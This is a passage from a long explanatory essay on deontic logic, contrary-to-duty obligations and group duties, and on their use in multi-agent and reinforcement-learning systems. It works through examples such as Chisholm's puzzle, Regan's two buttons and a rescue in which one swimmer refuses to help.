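| None | Rules 1, 2 and 3 | No fence |
| There is a fence | Rules 2 and 3 | The fence is white |
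| There is a cliff | Rules 1 and 2; rules 2 and 3 | Nothing about the fence |
| There is a fence and a cliff | Rules 2 and 3 | There is a fence, and it is white |

Pigozzi and van der Torre show that the same method works for Chisholm's story. The three norms are independent, and once it is settled that Jones is not going, he ought not to say he is coming.

The cliff makes the cottage example harder. In the third row, the owner of a bare plot by the cliff gets no answer about whether to build a fence, because one set of norms forbids it, the other requires it, and the method keeps only what both agree on. To resolve this, the designers would have to specify that rule 3 takes priority over rule 1.

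*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) expresses duties in a working programming language, answer set programming, and argues that this resolves the old paradoxes. Each obligation becomes a constraint that rejects any world in which the obligation is unmet, and a programmer can include or exclude individual norms. If a cottage already has a fence, someone still has to decide which constraints to leave out.

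### A duty that disappears and a duty that shouldn't exist

The second and fourth rows of the table have a more serious problem. In both, the method discards rule 1, although the village owner has violated it and the clifftop owner has not. The output for the village includes the duty to make the fence white but omits the duty not to have a fence. Logicians call this the drowning problem. Pigozzi and van der Torre point out that the logic no longer registers a violation and the owner no longer has a reason to take the fence down. The reviewer's duty to read the change would also disappear, as it does if duties expire.

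The obvious fix is to keep violated duties by requiring the output to be consistent only with itself, not with the facts. The earlier example of a broken promise and the apology owed for it shows the result.

| Requirement on the output | Resulting duties | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the facts | Apologise | The broken duty has disappeared |
| Consistent with itself | Keep the promise; apologise; do both | The duty to do both makes no sense |

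Keeping a promise and apologising for breaking it are consistent in the logic, so it combines the two duties, which is the pragmatic oddity again. The two defects are closely connected, and a designer who fixes one in the simplest way introduces the other. Chains of repair can also produce this oddity, because they keep the violated duty in force alongside its fallback.

As a remedy, Governatori, Silvano Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo proposed a logic in 2020 that combines two duties into one only if neither depends on a violation of the other. The logic can check this because it constructs an explicit proof for every duty. The proof that you ought to apologise uses the fact that you broke the promise, so the logic doesn't combine that duty with the duty to keep the promise. If you also ought to water your neighbour's plants, it can still derive a duty to keep the promise and water the plants.

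This seems right for the software team. The reviewer ought to have read the change, and because the reviewer didn't, the deployer ought to hold it. But the team has no duty to ensure both that the reviewer has read the change and that the deployer still holds it.

Under this remedy, the drafter may still have to spell out which duties apply together. Someone who misses a payment deadline usually ought to pay both the original sum and interest. The duty to pay interest depends on the missed deadline, so a logic that does not combine it with the violated duty may not produce the joint duty the creditor wants. It is safer to write the fallback out in full: "If the payment is late, pay the sum and the interest."

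### Severity and the order of repair

A chain ranks the violations within it, but a system usually has several chains, and sometimes its agents can keep to one only by breaking another. Gasparini, Norman and colleagues, in *Severity-Sensitive Robustness Analysis in Normative Systems*, propose stating separately how serious each violation is. In their example, a surveillance drone, a helicopter and a patrol boat guard a restricted area of sea under five norms:

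1. The drone ought to monitor the area.
2. If the drone does not monitor it, the helicopter ought to.
3. If an unauthorised vessel is in the area, one of the three ought to intercept it.
4. If none of them intercepts it, one of them ought to report it to headquarters.
5. The drone ought not to reveal its location.

Norms 2 and 4 are fallbacks for norms 1 and 3. Neither aircraft can monitor and intercept at the same time, and the drone reveals its location if it intercepts a vessel.

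Suppose a vessel has entered the area and the boat is busy. In one outcome, the drone keeps monitoring and somebody reports the vessel, but nobody intercepts it. This violates only norm 3. In another, the drone intercepts the vessel while the helicopter takes over the monitoring, which violates norms 1 and 5. If all violations count equally, the first outcome is better. It ranks at level 2 and the second at level 3, where level 1 is full compliance.

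The sea guard would presumably prefer to stop the vessel, so Gasparini and colleagues treat violations of norms 3 and 4 as the most severe, followed by norm 2, and then norms 1 and 5. Outcome A now ranks above outcome B if A meets an obligation that B violates, and every obligation that only A violates is less severe than that one. Interception by the drone stays at level 3, while only reporting the vessel drops to level 6. The worst outcome, which violates all five norms, moves from level 6 to level 15.

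The severity order doesn't have to match the order of repair. Norm 2 is only a fallback, but violating it is worse than violating norm 1, because then nobody is watching the area. Norms 3 and 4 are not ranked against each other, but outcomes that violate norm 4 still come lower, from level 10 down, because anyone who violates norm 4 has already violated norm 3.

Gasparini and colleagues object to using numerical penalties for this, even though they might seem simpler, because penalties can be added up. If robbery typically carries six months in prison and murder 25 years, it doesn't follow that one murder is as bad as 50 robberies. Courts also set penalties afterwards, when they know the circumstances, whereas an agent has to choose beforehand.

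Once the outcomes are ranked, a model checker can search for ways to reach the bad ones. A model checker is a program that takes a description of a system and determines whether the system can ever reach a given state. Gasparini and colleagues encode the sea-guard example for a checker called PRISM and give sample queries. One tests whether a vessel could go unintercepted and unreported while the agents violate nothing as severe as norm 5. This query reveals little, because the agents can stay within that limit only by complying fully, so the answer has to be no. They also suggest testing whether the team could intercept four vessels without ever leaving the area unmonitored, which is much more useful because nobody could work out the answer just by reading the norms.

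The example shows how to answer such questions with a standard tool, but it is not evidence about a working system. It describes a fixed situation without deadlines. It also assigns a severity to each norm separately, so it cannot express that two moderate violations might be disastrous together. The norms must not conflict, so a designer would first have to rewrite the cottage rules, for example as "if there is no cliff, there ought to be no fence".

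Gasparini and colleagues concede that chains could in principle do everything their severity order does. Given any ranking, a designer could require the outcomes at level 1, or failing that, those at level 2, and so on. But the designer would have to know the full ranking in advance, which has 15 levels even in this small example, and comparing five norms is much easier.

### Fallback duties in agents that learn

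So far, designers have written the rules and used a logic to work out what follows. A reinforcement-learning agent instead learns by trial and error which action earns the most reward in each situation, and the resulting assignment of actions to situations is called a policy. Such an agent may learn to avoid violations without learning what to do after one. If the penalty is the same however many duties are broken, an agent that has already broken one gains nothing by meeting the fallback. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) acknowledged that its method might fail on contrary-to-duty obligations. It suggested larger penalties for larger violations, but left open whether an agent could learn from them unaided.

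*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) presents a way to check for a fallback duty. In its example, a delivery drone carries hazardous material to a hospital across a small grid in high wind. Each move succeeds 70% of the time, and otherwise the drone slips in another direction. In the paper's logic, an agent ought to bring about whatever all its reward-maximising strategies guarantee.

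For the test, they put a high reward on a checkpoint, which gave the drone a duty to reach it on the next move with a probability of at least 0.7. If the wind pushed the drone north towards a playground instead, its fallback duty was to return to its starting point with a probability of at least 0.6 and try again. They forced the drone north and verified the fallback duty from there. Other fallback duties can be checked the same way, by finding the states that a violation would lead to and verifying the fallback from each of them.

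Designers can run this kind of check before they release an agent, and the underlying tool can handle fairly large models. In a separate test without fallback duties, it took about 20 to 25 seconds to check an obligation in a model with 50,000 states. But the drone had only one fallback, and it needed that fallback because of the wind, not because it or another agent had chosen to break a rule. The duty also came from the rewards, so the check showed only that going back was the best move given those rewards, which doesn't help if the designers chose them badly.

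Memory is another difficulty. In a different experiment, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas allowed the drone to fly over the playground if it first visited the checkpoint for a safety inspection. The policy that visited the checkpoint scored less than 40, against almost 120 for one that avoided the playground. The drone's policy depended only on its current position, so it could not switch to the shorter route after the inspection. Such a policy would also be unable to follow any fallback duty if the violation left no trace in the current situation. The drone could respond to being blown north because its position showed that this had happened.

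*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) presents an algorithm that enforces a constraint during learning. The algorithm starts with a policy that meets the constraint, such as reaching a goal with at least a given probability while avoiding a hazard. It then goes through the states one at a time and changes an action only if the new action keeps the probability high enough and earns more reward. Makarova and Abbas prove that this ends in a policy that no single permitted change can improve.

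A policy that differs in several places at once may still be better. In tests on two small models, the algorithm found the best policy for the one with four states. On the one with six, it got stuck on a policy worth 26.03, when the best was worth 78.71. Occasional random changes helped it escape, but under the harder of the two constraints tested on the larger model, it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

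Makarova and Abbas did not test a contrary-to-duty obligation, and their method doesn't obviously provide for one. It searches only among policies that meet the constraint. When no policy can meet it, the method has no policies to search, and this is when an agent needs a fallback.

A different line of work penalises each violation separately. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, report case studies in which this approach handled contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and duties with deadlines. They punish violations instead of rewarding compliance because a reward for compliance can teach an agent to prolong its task. The agent complies with "if there is a fence, it ought to be white" whenever there is no fence, so it can keep earning the reward until the task ends.

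The method attaches a small automaton to each norm to track whether the norm has been triggered and broken. The agent learns from both its situation and the states of these automata, which gives it the memory that the delivery drone lacked. For example, a fence might carry a penalty of 10, plus 5 if it isn't white. In the village, the penalty is then 10 for a white fence and 15 for a red one, so painting a red fence white is worthwhile even after the agent has broken the rule against fences. At the cliff, an exemption cancels the penalty for having a fence. If the rule against fences applies continuously, the penalty recurs for as long as the fence stands, so the agent has a reason to take it down.

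The sizes of the penalties matter a great deal, because an agent that gains more from a fence than it loses in penalties will build one. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025) replaces trial and error with an algorithm that calculates the penalties from a strict order of priority among the norms. The algorithm treats each norm as a separate objective and guarantees that the best policy violates the norms as little as possible in that order.

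Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, explain that under a strict order, an agent that can never rule out the worst violation will give up its task and all its lesser duties to reduce that risk even slightly. If shipping faulty code is the worst violation, for example, a deployer would never release anything, because every release might contain a fault.

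Their alternative is to search for penalties that produce good behaviour overall. A large improvement on a minor norm can then outweigh a slightly higher risk of violating a major one. They combined this with neural networks, which can handle far more situations than the earlier methods, and trained agents that learned difficult norms in the arcade game Pac-Man. But enough minor violations can again add up to a serious one, which Gasparini and colleagues wanted to rule out in their example of robbery and murder. Gasparini and colleagues' severity order compares outcomes that have already happened, but an agent acting under uncertainty must also decide how much risk of the worst outcome it may accept.

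## The debt and the receipt: whether an agent may count on the others

When the deployer plans its work, it can count on a review that ought to happen, or only on one that has already happened. The logician David Makinson discusses this choice using an everyday example, which he credits to the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. John owes Peter $1,000, and two norms apply:

- If John owes Peter $1,000, John ought to pay it.
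- If John pays, Peter ought to give him a receipt.

John has not paid yet. Does Peter already have a duty to write the receipt?

Deontic detachment, which derives duties from what ought to be the case, implies that Peter ought to give John a receipt because John ought to pay him, even if John hasn't paid yet. Makinson disagrees, as most people would, and holds that Peter's duty begins only when John pays. Giving John the receipt early could also hurt Peter, because John could use it as proof of a payment he never made.

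### Counting on oneself and counting on others

Linking norms in this way is sometimes fine, as in Makinson's other example, which comes from instructions to authors. If the text area of a page is 25 by 15 centimetres, the main text ought to be in 12-point type, and if the main text is in 12-point type, the list of references ought to be in 10-point. An author with a text area of that size ought therefore to set the references in 10-point type, and can work this out before typing anything.

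One author controls both type sizes, but John controls the payment and Peter controls the receipt. Makinson concludes that norms can be linked only when the same agent is responsible for all of them. Pigozzi and van der Torre turn this into a principle for groups, in which agents assume that they will comply with their own norms but not that others will comply with theirs.

Makinson adds a condition about time. If each step ought to happen "eventually" after the one before, the last step ought to happen eventually too. But if each step ought to happen within an hour of the one before, two steps may take two hours, so we can't conclude that the last ought to happen within one hour.

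*Obligations in a Responsible World* (Olde Loohuis, 2009) makes the opposite assumption, that agents are responsible, and defines obligations on that basis. Under this assumption, Peter could take it for granted that John will pay. The proposal modifies a theory of action and obligation by the philosopher John Horty and is meant to answer some objections to it.

The choice between these assumptions probably depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Peter can reasonably count on the payment when he buys a receipt book, but not when he signs the receipt. Similarly, the deployer might reserve a time for the release before the review is finished. If the review never takes place, the deployer has wasted a time slot, which is much less serious than shipping unread code.

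As with Jones and his neighbours, a compromise is to derive only a joint duty, that John pays and Peter gives a receipt. Pigozzi and van der Torre suggest that this may be less troublesome, since it only describes the ideal outcome. But neither man can bring about that outcome alone, and the joint duty doesn't tell Peter what to do while he waits.

### Working out each agent's duties separately

Pigozzi and van der Torre give a procedure that follows Makinson's principle. It requires a list of the known facts and a record of which agent, if any, controls each thing that could happen. For each agent in turn:

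1. Select the norms whose required results that agent controls. Leave out any norm whose result is impossible given the facts and the norm's own condition.
2. Find the selected norms whose conditions follow from the facts, and add their results to the agent's duties.
3. Repeat step 2, treating the agent's own duties as if it had already met them, until no new duties appear.

The group's duties are then all of its agents' duties taken together. Step 3 lets an agent count on itself, but no agent can count on the others, because the procedure never adds one agent's duties to the facts used for another.

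The receipt example gives these results.

| Known facts | John's duties | Peter's duties |
|---|---|---|
| John owes the money | Pay | None |
| John owes the money and has paid | Pay (already met) | Give a receipt |
| John owes the money and will certainly not pay | None | None |

Pigozzi and van der Torre do not discuss the last row, but it follows from their definition. Step 1 leaves out the norm about paying because the facts rule out payment, so John's duty disappears just when he violates it, which is the drowning problem again. The norms also give Peter no duty to respond to the unpaid debt. A further norm, "If John owes the money and does not pay, Peter ought to send a reminder", would give Peter a duty in the last row, but John's violation would still need a separate record.

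A second example has three norms and tests how strictly the procedure should separate the agents. Agent 1 controls a, agent 2 controls b₁ and b₂, and nobody controls p:

- If p, then a ought to be the case.
- If a, then b₁ ought to be the case.
- If a and b₁, then b₂ ought to be the case.

In the software team, p could stand for the arrival of a change, a for the reviewer reading it, b₁ for the deployer releasing it, and b₂ for the deployer announcing the release. When the change arrives, only the reviewer has a duty. Once the reviewer has read it, the deployer ought to release it. The deployer may then count on its own release, so it also ought to announce the release.

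Pigozzi and van der Torre think it would be a mistake to reject the third norm for this purpose just because its condition mentions something that another agent controls, as a stricter procedure might. The reading is already a known fact, so the deployer isn't assuming that the reviewer will comply.

The procedure is simple enough to program, but it covers only norms that each direct a single agent, does not represent time, and depends heavily on the list of facts being accurate. Pigozzi and van der Torre leave its logical properties to future work.

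### Contracts between components

Engineers use similar conditions when separate teams design the parts of a system. An assume-guarantee contract combines an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about its own behaviour. For example, the controller of a pump might guarantee that a water tank never overflows, assuming that a sensor reports the water level every second. The team that builds the sensor then has to guarantee those reports. Each team can check its component separately, and the parts fit together if other components or the environment reliably provide what each one assumes.

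In its simplest form, the contract is the material conditional "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds." As in Chisholm's puzzle, the conditional is true whenever the assumption is false. If the sensor stops reporting, the controller satisfies its contract whatever it does, even if it keeps pumping until the tank floods the building.

Peter's norm has the same form, but its gap is harmless because nobody needs a receipt for money that John hasn't paid. The tank can still overflow when the sensor fails, so the controller needs another duty for that case, such as "If no report arrives for three seconds, stop the pump and sound the alarm". This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, triggered by the sensor's failure. It has its own assumptions, including a working clock and a switch that can stop the pump. Designers should choose assumptions that are unlikely to fail at the same time as the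 sensor. If the sensor and the alarm share a power supply, for example, one fault could disable both.

Likewise, if the deployer's contract assumes that the reviewer has read each change, it needs a separate clause requiring the deployer to hold any unread change, with a condition the deployer can check for itself.

Conditional duties can also leave everyone waiting. Suppose John ought to pay once Peter has given him a receipt, and Peter ought to give the receipt once John has paid. Under the agent-by-agent procedure, neither has a duty to start. Both can comply forever without John paying, unless some norm requires one of them to go first.

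### Professor Procrastinate

Makinson's principle lets agents count on themselves, but that is not always safe either. *Aggregative Deontic Detachment for Normative Reasoning* (Parent and van der Torre, 2014) discusses an example by the philosopher John Broome. You ought to exercise hard every day, and if you do, you ought to eat heartily. If you aren't going to exercise, it would be odd to conclude that you ought to eat heartily. The paper's logic therefore yields only the joint duty to exercise and eat heartily.

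The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter raise the same difficulty with the example of Professor Procrastinate, who has been invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. But if he accepted, he would keep putting the review off and never write it, even though nothing would prevent him from doing so. Horty assigns these values to the possible outcomes.

| Does he accept? | Does he write the review? | Value |
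|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10 |
| Yes | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | 4 |
| No | No | 5 |

If he declines, a less competent reviewer takes the job. Writing the review anyway would then waste his time, so it is worth 4 rather than 5.

Possibilism is the view that we should judge an action by what the agent could do afterwards. Procrastinate could accept and then write the review, which would be best, so he ought to accept. Actualism is the view that we should judge it by what the agent would in fact do afterwards. If he accepted, he would not write the review, so he ought to decline.

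Horty represents the two views by evaluating the professor's choices either together or separately. If his present and later choices are evaluated as one plan, the best plan begins with accepting. If only the present choice is evaluated, accepting could lead to 10 or 0 and declining to 4 or 5, so it no longer follows that he ought to accept. But Pigozzi and van der Torre note that the second approach treats the professor as if he were gambling on his own later choice. In the story, he will not write the review, which is why the actualist thinks he should decline.

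Possibilism can lead the professor to the worst outcome. Actualism avoids that outcome but lets him escape a duty through his own laziness, much as Jones could escape the duty to help his neighbours by deciding to stay at home. The editor's decision is easier, because an editor who knows the professor's habits should ask someone else, whatever the professor ought to do.

In practice, neither of them would be certain. Suppose he will write the review with probability q if he accepts, and won't write it if he declines. Accepting is worth 10q on average and declining is worth 5, so accepting is better when q is above one half. The same calculation could help a company decide whether to give a job to an agent that often leaves such jobs unfinished, provided the company has a reliable record of how often that happens.

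### Two drivers on a one-lane road

Each person's part is at least clear in these examples, but in another of Horty's it is not. Two drivers are heading towards each other on a one-lane road, with no time to stop or communicate. Each must either swerve or carry on. They can swerve in only one direction, so they will collide if both swerve, and they will also collide if neither does. Horty gives an outcome without a collision the value 1 and a collision the value 0.

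Horty has one "ought" for people who are still deciding what to do. As Pigozzi and van der Torre explain it, one action is better than another if all its possible outcomes are at least as good as all those of the other, and the reverse is not true. Swerving and carrying on could each lead to an outcome worth 1 or 0, so neither is better and the driver has no duty to do either.

A different "ought", suited to looking back on a decision, takes the other driver's choice as given. If both drivers carried on and crashed, either could say afterwards, "I ought to have swerved." Horty thinks a driver may regret carrying on but does not deserve blame for it, since swerving could also have led to a collision.

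Each driver is right in hindsight that they could have avoided the crash by swerving, but if both had swerved, they would still have crashed. Any rule that gives the two drivers the same instruction has this problem. They need one that assigns each a different action, such as "The driver going uphill carries on and the other swerves." But if one driver ignores it, the other needs to find out in time to do something else.

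### Two buttons

Each driver could say they had no way of knowing what the other would do. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, shows that a pair can do badly even when each agent does the best it can given what the other actually does. In Regan's example, two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button. They want the same outcome, and neither can influence the other's choice. The table gives each result's value to the world as a whole.

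| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

Act utilitarianism is the theory that an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences. If Whiff and Poof both push, both act rightly. They also both act rightly if neither pushes, because if either had pushed alone, the value would have fallen from 6 to 0. So both can follow the theory and still produce 6 when they could have produced 10.

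The problem arises because each agent treats the other's behaviour as part of the circumstances. Their interests do not conflict, since a better result for one is a better result for both. Regan agrees that both should obviously push, but argues that act utilitarianism does not explain why, because two agents who both fail to push can still satisfy it.

Another rule is that everyone should do their part in the pattern that would be best if all complied, which is close to assuming a responsible world. Under this rule, both agents push and get 10. But if Poof doesn't push, the rule still requires Whiff to push, and the result is 0. The rule works well only if everyone follows it, whereas act utilitarianism makes each agent's choice the best response to the other's.

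Regan wants a theory that avoids both failures. He calls a theory "adaptable" if the agents who satisfy it, however many there are, always produce the best result they can as a group, given how everyone else behaves. This property is attractive to a designer because it would hold whether one agent followed its instructions or all of them did.

### Cooperate with whoever is cooperating

Regan's own theory, cooperative utilitarianism, requires each agent to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating, in producing the best result possible given how the others behave. In outline, an agent follows five steps:

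1. Be ready to do its part in a joint plan.
2. Identify the other agents who are willing and able to cooperate.
3. Find out how the remaining agents are behaving, or how they would respond to what the cooperators do.
4. Work out the best plan for the cooperators in view of that behaviour.
5. Do its own part in the plan.

Here is what the theory requires of Whiff in four cases.

| Poof | Whiff's duty | Result |
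|---|---|---|
| Follows the theory too | Push | 10 |
| Does not cooperate, but pushes for selfish reasons | Push | 10 |
| Does not cooperate, and does not push | Do not push | 6 |
| Is willing to cooperate, but misreads the situation and does not push | Do not push | 6 |

When nobody else is cooperating, the theory requires the same act as act utilitarianism. It improves on act utilitarianism when both agents are willing to cooperate, because neither can then satisfy the theory by treating the other's failure to push as a fixed fact.

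In the last case, if Whiff checked only that Poof was willing, Whiff would push and the result would be 0. The full theory therefore requires agents to check one another's reasoning as well as their willingness. If a willing agent has made a mistake, the others have to remove it from the group and plan again.

Cooperators also need correct beliefs about what the others believe. Whiff must know that Poof is willing, understands the buttons, and recognises Whiff as a cooperator. Otherwise two willing agents might each mistake the other for a non-cooperator and settle for an outcome worth 6. It is enough for Whiff to know that Poof has reasoned correctly and will act on the conclusion, without independently predicting that Poof will push.

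Regan shows that it is not enough to require each agent to do whatever the five steps would recommend, without requiring the reasoning itself. Suppose both agents are selfish and neither pushes. If Whiff had gone through the steps, Whiff would have found Poof unwilling and decided not to push, and the same is true of Poof. Both have therefore done what the steps would have recommended, but the result is still 6.

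Regan proves that no theory can be adaptable if it requires only that agents perform certain acts and requires nothing of how they decide. This matters for testing AI agents, because a tester who sees only that neither agent pushed cannot tell whether one of them was ready to cooperate and responded sensibly to a partner that wasn't.

When several plans are equally good, Regan's extended theory has cooperators choose a tentative plan, check whether the others have chosen the same one, and revise the choice if they have not. That could work for agents that can exchange messages. The drivers have two equally good plans, since either could be the one to swerve, but they have no time for this procedure.

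### Too much to know

Regan accepts that people usually could not apply his theory in full, because they would have to examine the willingness, knowledge and reasoning of everyone involved, and start again whenever they found a mistake. He replies that the theory is an account of what is right, and that in practice agents can use a shorter version, as followers of other theories use rules of thumb. In the shorter version, agents look for others who seem willing, estimate what everyone else will do, choose a sensible plan and do their part. In a large group, they need only estimate how many are willing.

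This makes the theory usable but loses the guarantee. An agent using the shorter version may overlook a partner's mistake, and then the cooperators may not get the best result available. Regan admits that such an agent is less likely to satisfy his theory than an agent following a good act-utilitarian rule of thumb is to satisfy act utilitarianism.

A related objection is that agents cannot have a duty to hold correct beliefs when they lack the evidence. Regan answers that they are capable of holding the right beliefs, even if they cannot tell which ones those are. That may be enough for a theory of what is right, but it is little help to someone writing instructions, because a deployer cannot carry out an instruction such as "Believe correctly whether the reviewer read the change."

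Checking can also take a lot of time or even cause harm. Regan imagines a mad telepath who will blow up Macy's department store if Whiff uses the theory to decide about the button. He concedes that the theory fails in this case, but argues that every theory must fail somewhere. A theory that governs only acts cannot be adaptable, and one that also governs how agents decide is open to this kind of interference. In practice, the concern is delay, because a team that spends ten minutes of an emergency finding out who is willing to help may lose more than it gains.

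The philosopher Derek Parfit doubts that the theory is needed. In the rough draft *What We Together Do* (1988), he argues that if neither agent pushes, each has acted rightly but the two together have acted wrongly, just as people who are each weak can be strong together. An act-utilitarian can simply add that a group acts rightly only if it produces the best result it could have. This doesn't explain how to achieve that result, but Parfit thinks it doesn't have to, because agents should be guided by what they have reason to believe.

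He illustrates this with miners trapped by rising floodwater, who are equally likely to be in shaft A or shaft B. Closing one gate saves ten lives if the miners are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B, and closing a second gate does the reverse. Closing a third saves nine in either case. The rescuers ought to close the third gate, even though they know that one of the others would save ten. Similarly, the deployer's duty to hold an unread change can be right even if the code is sound and releasing it would have been better, because the deployer doesn't know that the code is sound.

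In Regan's button case, Parfit advises each agent to predict what the other will do. If p is the probability that Poof pushes, the expected value for Whiff is 10p from pushing and 6(1 − p) from not pushing. Pushing is better when p is above 3/8, so Whiff should push even if Poof is equally likely to do either.

The prediction might seem circular, because Whiff has to predict Poof while Poof predicts Whiff. Parfit answers with the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of salience, that people often coordinate on an option that stands out. Suppose two rescuers save nine people if both choose A, ten if both choose B, ten if both choose C, and nobody if they choose differently. Each might choose A, even though it saves one person fewer, because B and C save the same number and only A stands out. With the buttons, the best outcome stands out because it is the only one worth 10.

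Parfit seems right that two people who understood the buttons would usually manage without Regan's theory. He admits, though, that predictions can go wrong. If a credible joker tells each agent that the other won't push, neither will, and Parfit blames the joker rather than the theory. Regan's theory requires agents to have correct beliefs about each other, so a pair fooled by the joker would not satisfy it. But a designer has to plan for false messages whichever theory is right. Sensible instructions would state the joint plan, so that agents don't have to guess what will stand out to the others, and specify what evidence justifies abandoning the plan.

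For the software team, the chain of repair already provides such a plan. If a deployer finds no second reviewer willing to read the change, it can only hold the change and stay ready. Regan cites Colin Strang's comparison with a lifeboat that takes two people to launch, where a lone volunteer can only stand by.

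## A rescue with one rescuer missing: dividing a group's duty

When a norm requires something that no single agent can do, working out duties agent by agent gives nobody a duty. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (Finley, 2023) describes such a case. Six children are drowning, and only three people, all equally good swimmers, can help. Each can save two children easily and three at most, so a fair division is two each.

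The swimmers are Ada, Ben and Cleo, and Cleo refuses to go in. Ada and Ben can do their shares by saving two children each, but then two children drown. To save everyone, they have to save three each, which means doing Cleo's share as well. Regan's rule, to cooperate with whoever is cooperating, requires them to save three each, but other philosophers deny that they have to. Anyone who writes duties for a group of agents must decide whether the others have to do a missing agent's share, and must also specify how they learn that it is missing and who then does which part of its work.

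### From the group's duty to each member's

A group's duty to save six children doesn't specify which rescuer should swim to which child, or who is to blame if a child drowns. Without a shared plan, Ada and Ben might both swim to the same child. The usual formal method uses a plan to divide the group's duty among its members. Designers divide the objective into tasks, assign the tasks to roles, and assign agents to the roles. The plan also needs organisational work, such as handing over tasks, passing on information and checking that others have done their part. In *Collective obligations, group plans and individual actions*, Tamminga and Duijf study when a plan that the members design and publicly adopt successfully coordinates them.

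Once the group ought to carry out a plan, logicians can separate several things that people mean by "responsible".

| Kind of responsibility | Test | Does Cleo have it? |
|---|---|---|
| For a task | The task is the agent's part of a plan that the group ought to carry out | Yes, for two children |
| Causal | The agent's conduct made a violation unavoidable, and acting otherwise would not have | Yes |
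| Blameworthiness | The agent is causally responsible and knew that its conduct would lead to a violation | Only if she knew that two of the children were hers to save |
| Accountability | The agent is blameworthy and had the task in the original plan | Yes, if she is blameworthy |

A reviewer who misses a deadline because the editor forgot to mention it is causally responsible for the delay but not blameworthy. "Accountability" has a narrow meaning here, since the test doesn't depend on whether Cleo must explain herself to anyone.

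The same logic contains a simple fallback duty. If an agent is assigned to monitor another and finds that the other agent has not done its task, the monitoring agent acquires the task. Suppose Ada was monitoring Cleo. Ada now ought to save four children, Cleo's two and her own two, but she can save only three. Ben acquires no extra duty because he was not monitoring anybody. The logic doesn't reveal this problem, because it assumes that agents are able to do whatever falls to them. If nobody was monitoring Cleo, nobody takes over her task. It would be better if saving Cleo's two children became the group's task again, so that Ada and Ben could save one each.

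The logic separates the new task from blame for the old one. The original plan did not assign Cleo's children to Ada, so taking them over does not make her accountable for them in this sense, and Cleo remains accountable.

### Who is addressed, who acts and who answers

*Group Norms for Multi-Agent Organisations* (Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos, 2016) distinguishes three sets of agents that a group norm can concern. The addressees are those the norm applies to, the actors are those who must do something, and the "responsibles" must see that the norm is upheld and may be sanctioned if it isn't. Under the rule that children under 16 must attend school, the children are both addressees and actors, but their parents are responsible. If a removal company agrees to move a piano and a specialist subcontractor does the lifting, the company is both addressee and responsible, and the subcontractor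 is the actor.

A group norm can require its members to act individually, all together, or through one or a few representatives, and it can hold them responsible in the same three ways. This gives nine kinds of group norm. For example, each employee may have to do a task, while management takes the blame if it isn't done. Or a whole class may have to clean its classroom together, and the class loses its morning break if it doesn't.

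In the formal version, each obligation specifies the three sets of agents, a result and a deadline. If the actors bring about the result before the deadline, no violation occurs. Otherwise, a violation occurs at the deadline, and its record lists all three sets. The outcome in the rescue example depends on how the designers write the norm. The table assumes that Cleo refuses and the others save two children each.

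| Norm | Recorded violation | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Each swimmer ought to save two children | Cleo's two rescues | Cleo |
| The three together ought to save six, and all are responsible | The group's rescue | Ada, Ben and Cleo |
| The three together ought to save six, and their captain is responsible | The group's rescue | The captain |

Under individual norms, it is clear exactly who defaulted, but nobody has a duty towards the last two children. A collective norm still covers those children, but under it Ada and Ben are responsible on the same terms as Cleo. It may also be too strict, because it requires the whole group to act together, so it is arguably still unmet if Ada and Ben save all six children without Cleo. A norm that lets some members act for the group avoids this problem, just as a project team meets a duty to file minutes when one member files them. If there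 is a captain, somebody has a reason to reorganise the rescue. But Aldewereld and colleagues rightly require that whoever is responsible has power over the actors, because a captain whom Ada and Ben can ignore would take the blame without being able to prevent the failure.

A sensible design would combine individual norms with a fallback for the group, such as "If Cleo does not go in, Ada and Ben ought to save one more child each." The framework would need triggering conditions to express this fallback, because its norms apply from the start until their deadline. Cleo's duty would also need a deadline before the children drown, because a violation occurs only at the deadline. If she ought to be in the water within 20 seconds, the others can respond once that time has passed.

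They could respond sooner if Cleo told them she wasn't going. Aldewereld and colleagues leave a gap in their decision procedure for agents that choose not to comply, and suggest that such an agent might alert its teammates or its manager. It seems better to make giving this warning a duty. An agent that won't do its task may still be willing to say so, and sending a warning takes very little effort. But the others can't rely on getting one, because a crashed agent won't send it.

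### Dividing the work again

After Cleo drops out, Ada and Ben need new shares. *Fair decomposition of group obligations* (Alechina, van der Hoek and Logan) shows how to calculate them. A group obligation is a sequence of steps, each with the actions that the group must perform at that step. Each agent offers to perform an action up to a certain number of times. An "implementation" gives each agent individual duties that stay within its offer and that together guarantee the group's result. In the paper's example, two flatmates divide a week of dusting, vacuuming, shopping and watering plants. Some combinations of offers fail because one person would have to dust and vacuum at the same time.

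Suppose the swimmers must make two rescues in each of three rounds, and nobody can make more than one rescue per round.

| Swimmers available | Most that each offers | Total offered | Division of six rescues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, Ben and Cleo | 2 | 6 | Two each |
| Ada and Ben | 2 | 4 | None exists |
| Ada and Ben | 3 | 6 | Three each |
| Ada | 3 | 3 | None exists |

Philosophers disagree about whether Ada and Ben may keep their offers at two. The method takes the offers as given, so it doesn't answer that question. It also lets designers add fairness constraints, for example that nobody works the same shift twice in a row. If one constraint were "nobody rescues more than two", no fair division would exist without Cleo, even if Ada and Ben were both willing to save three.

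"None exists" is also a poor instruction. Ada alone could save three children, but the method finds only divisions that achieve the whole result, so it would assign her nothing. The group therefore needs a fallback obligation with a lower target, such as saving as many children as possible.

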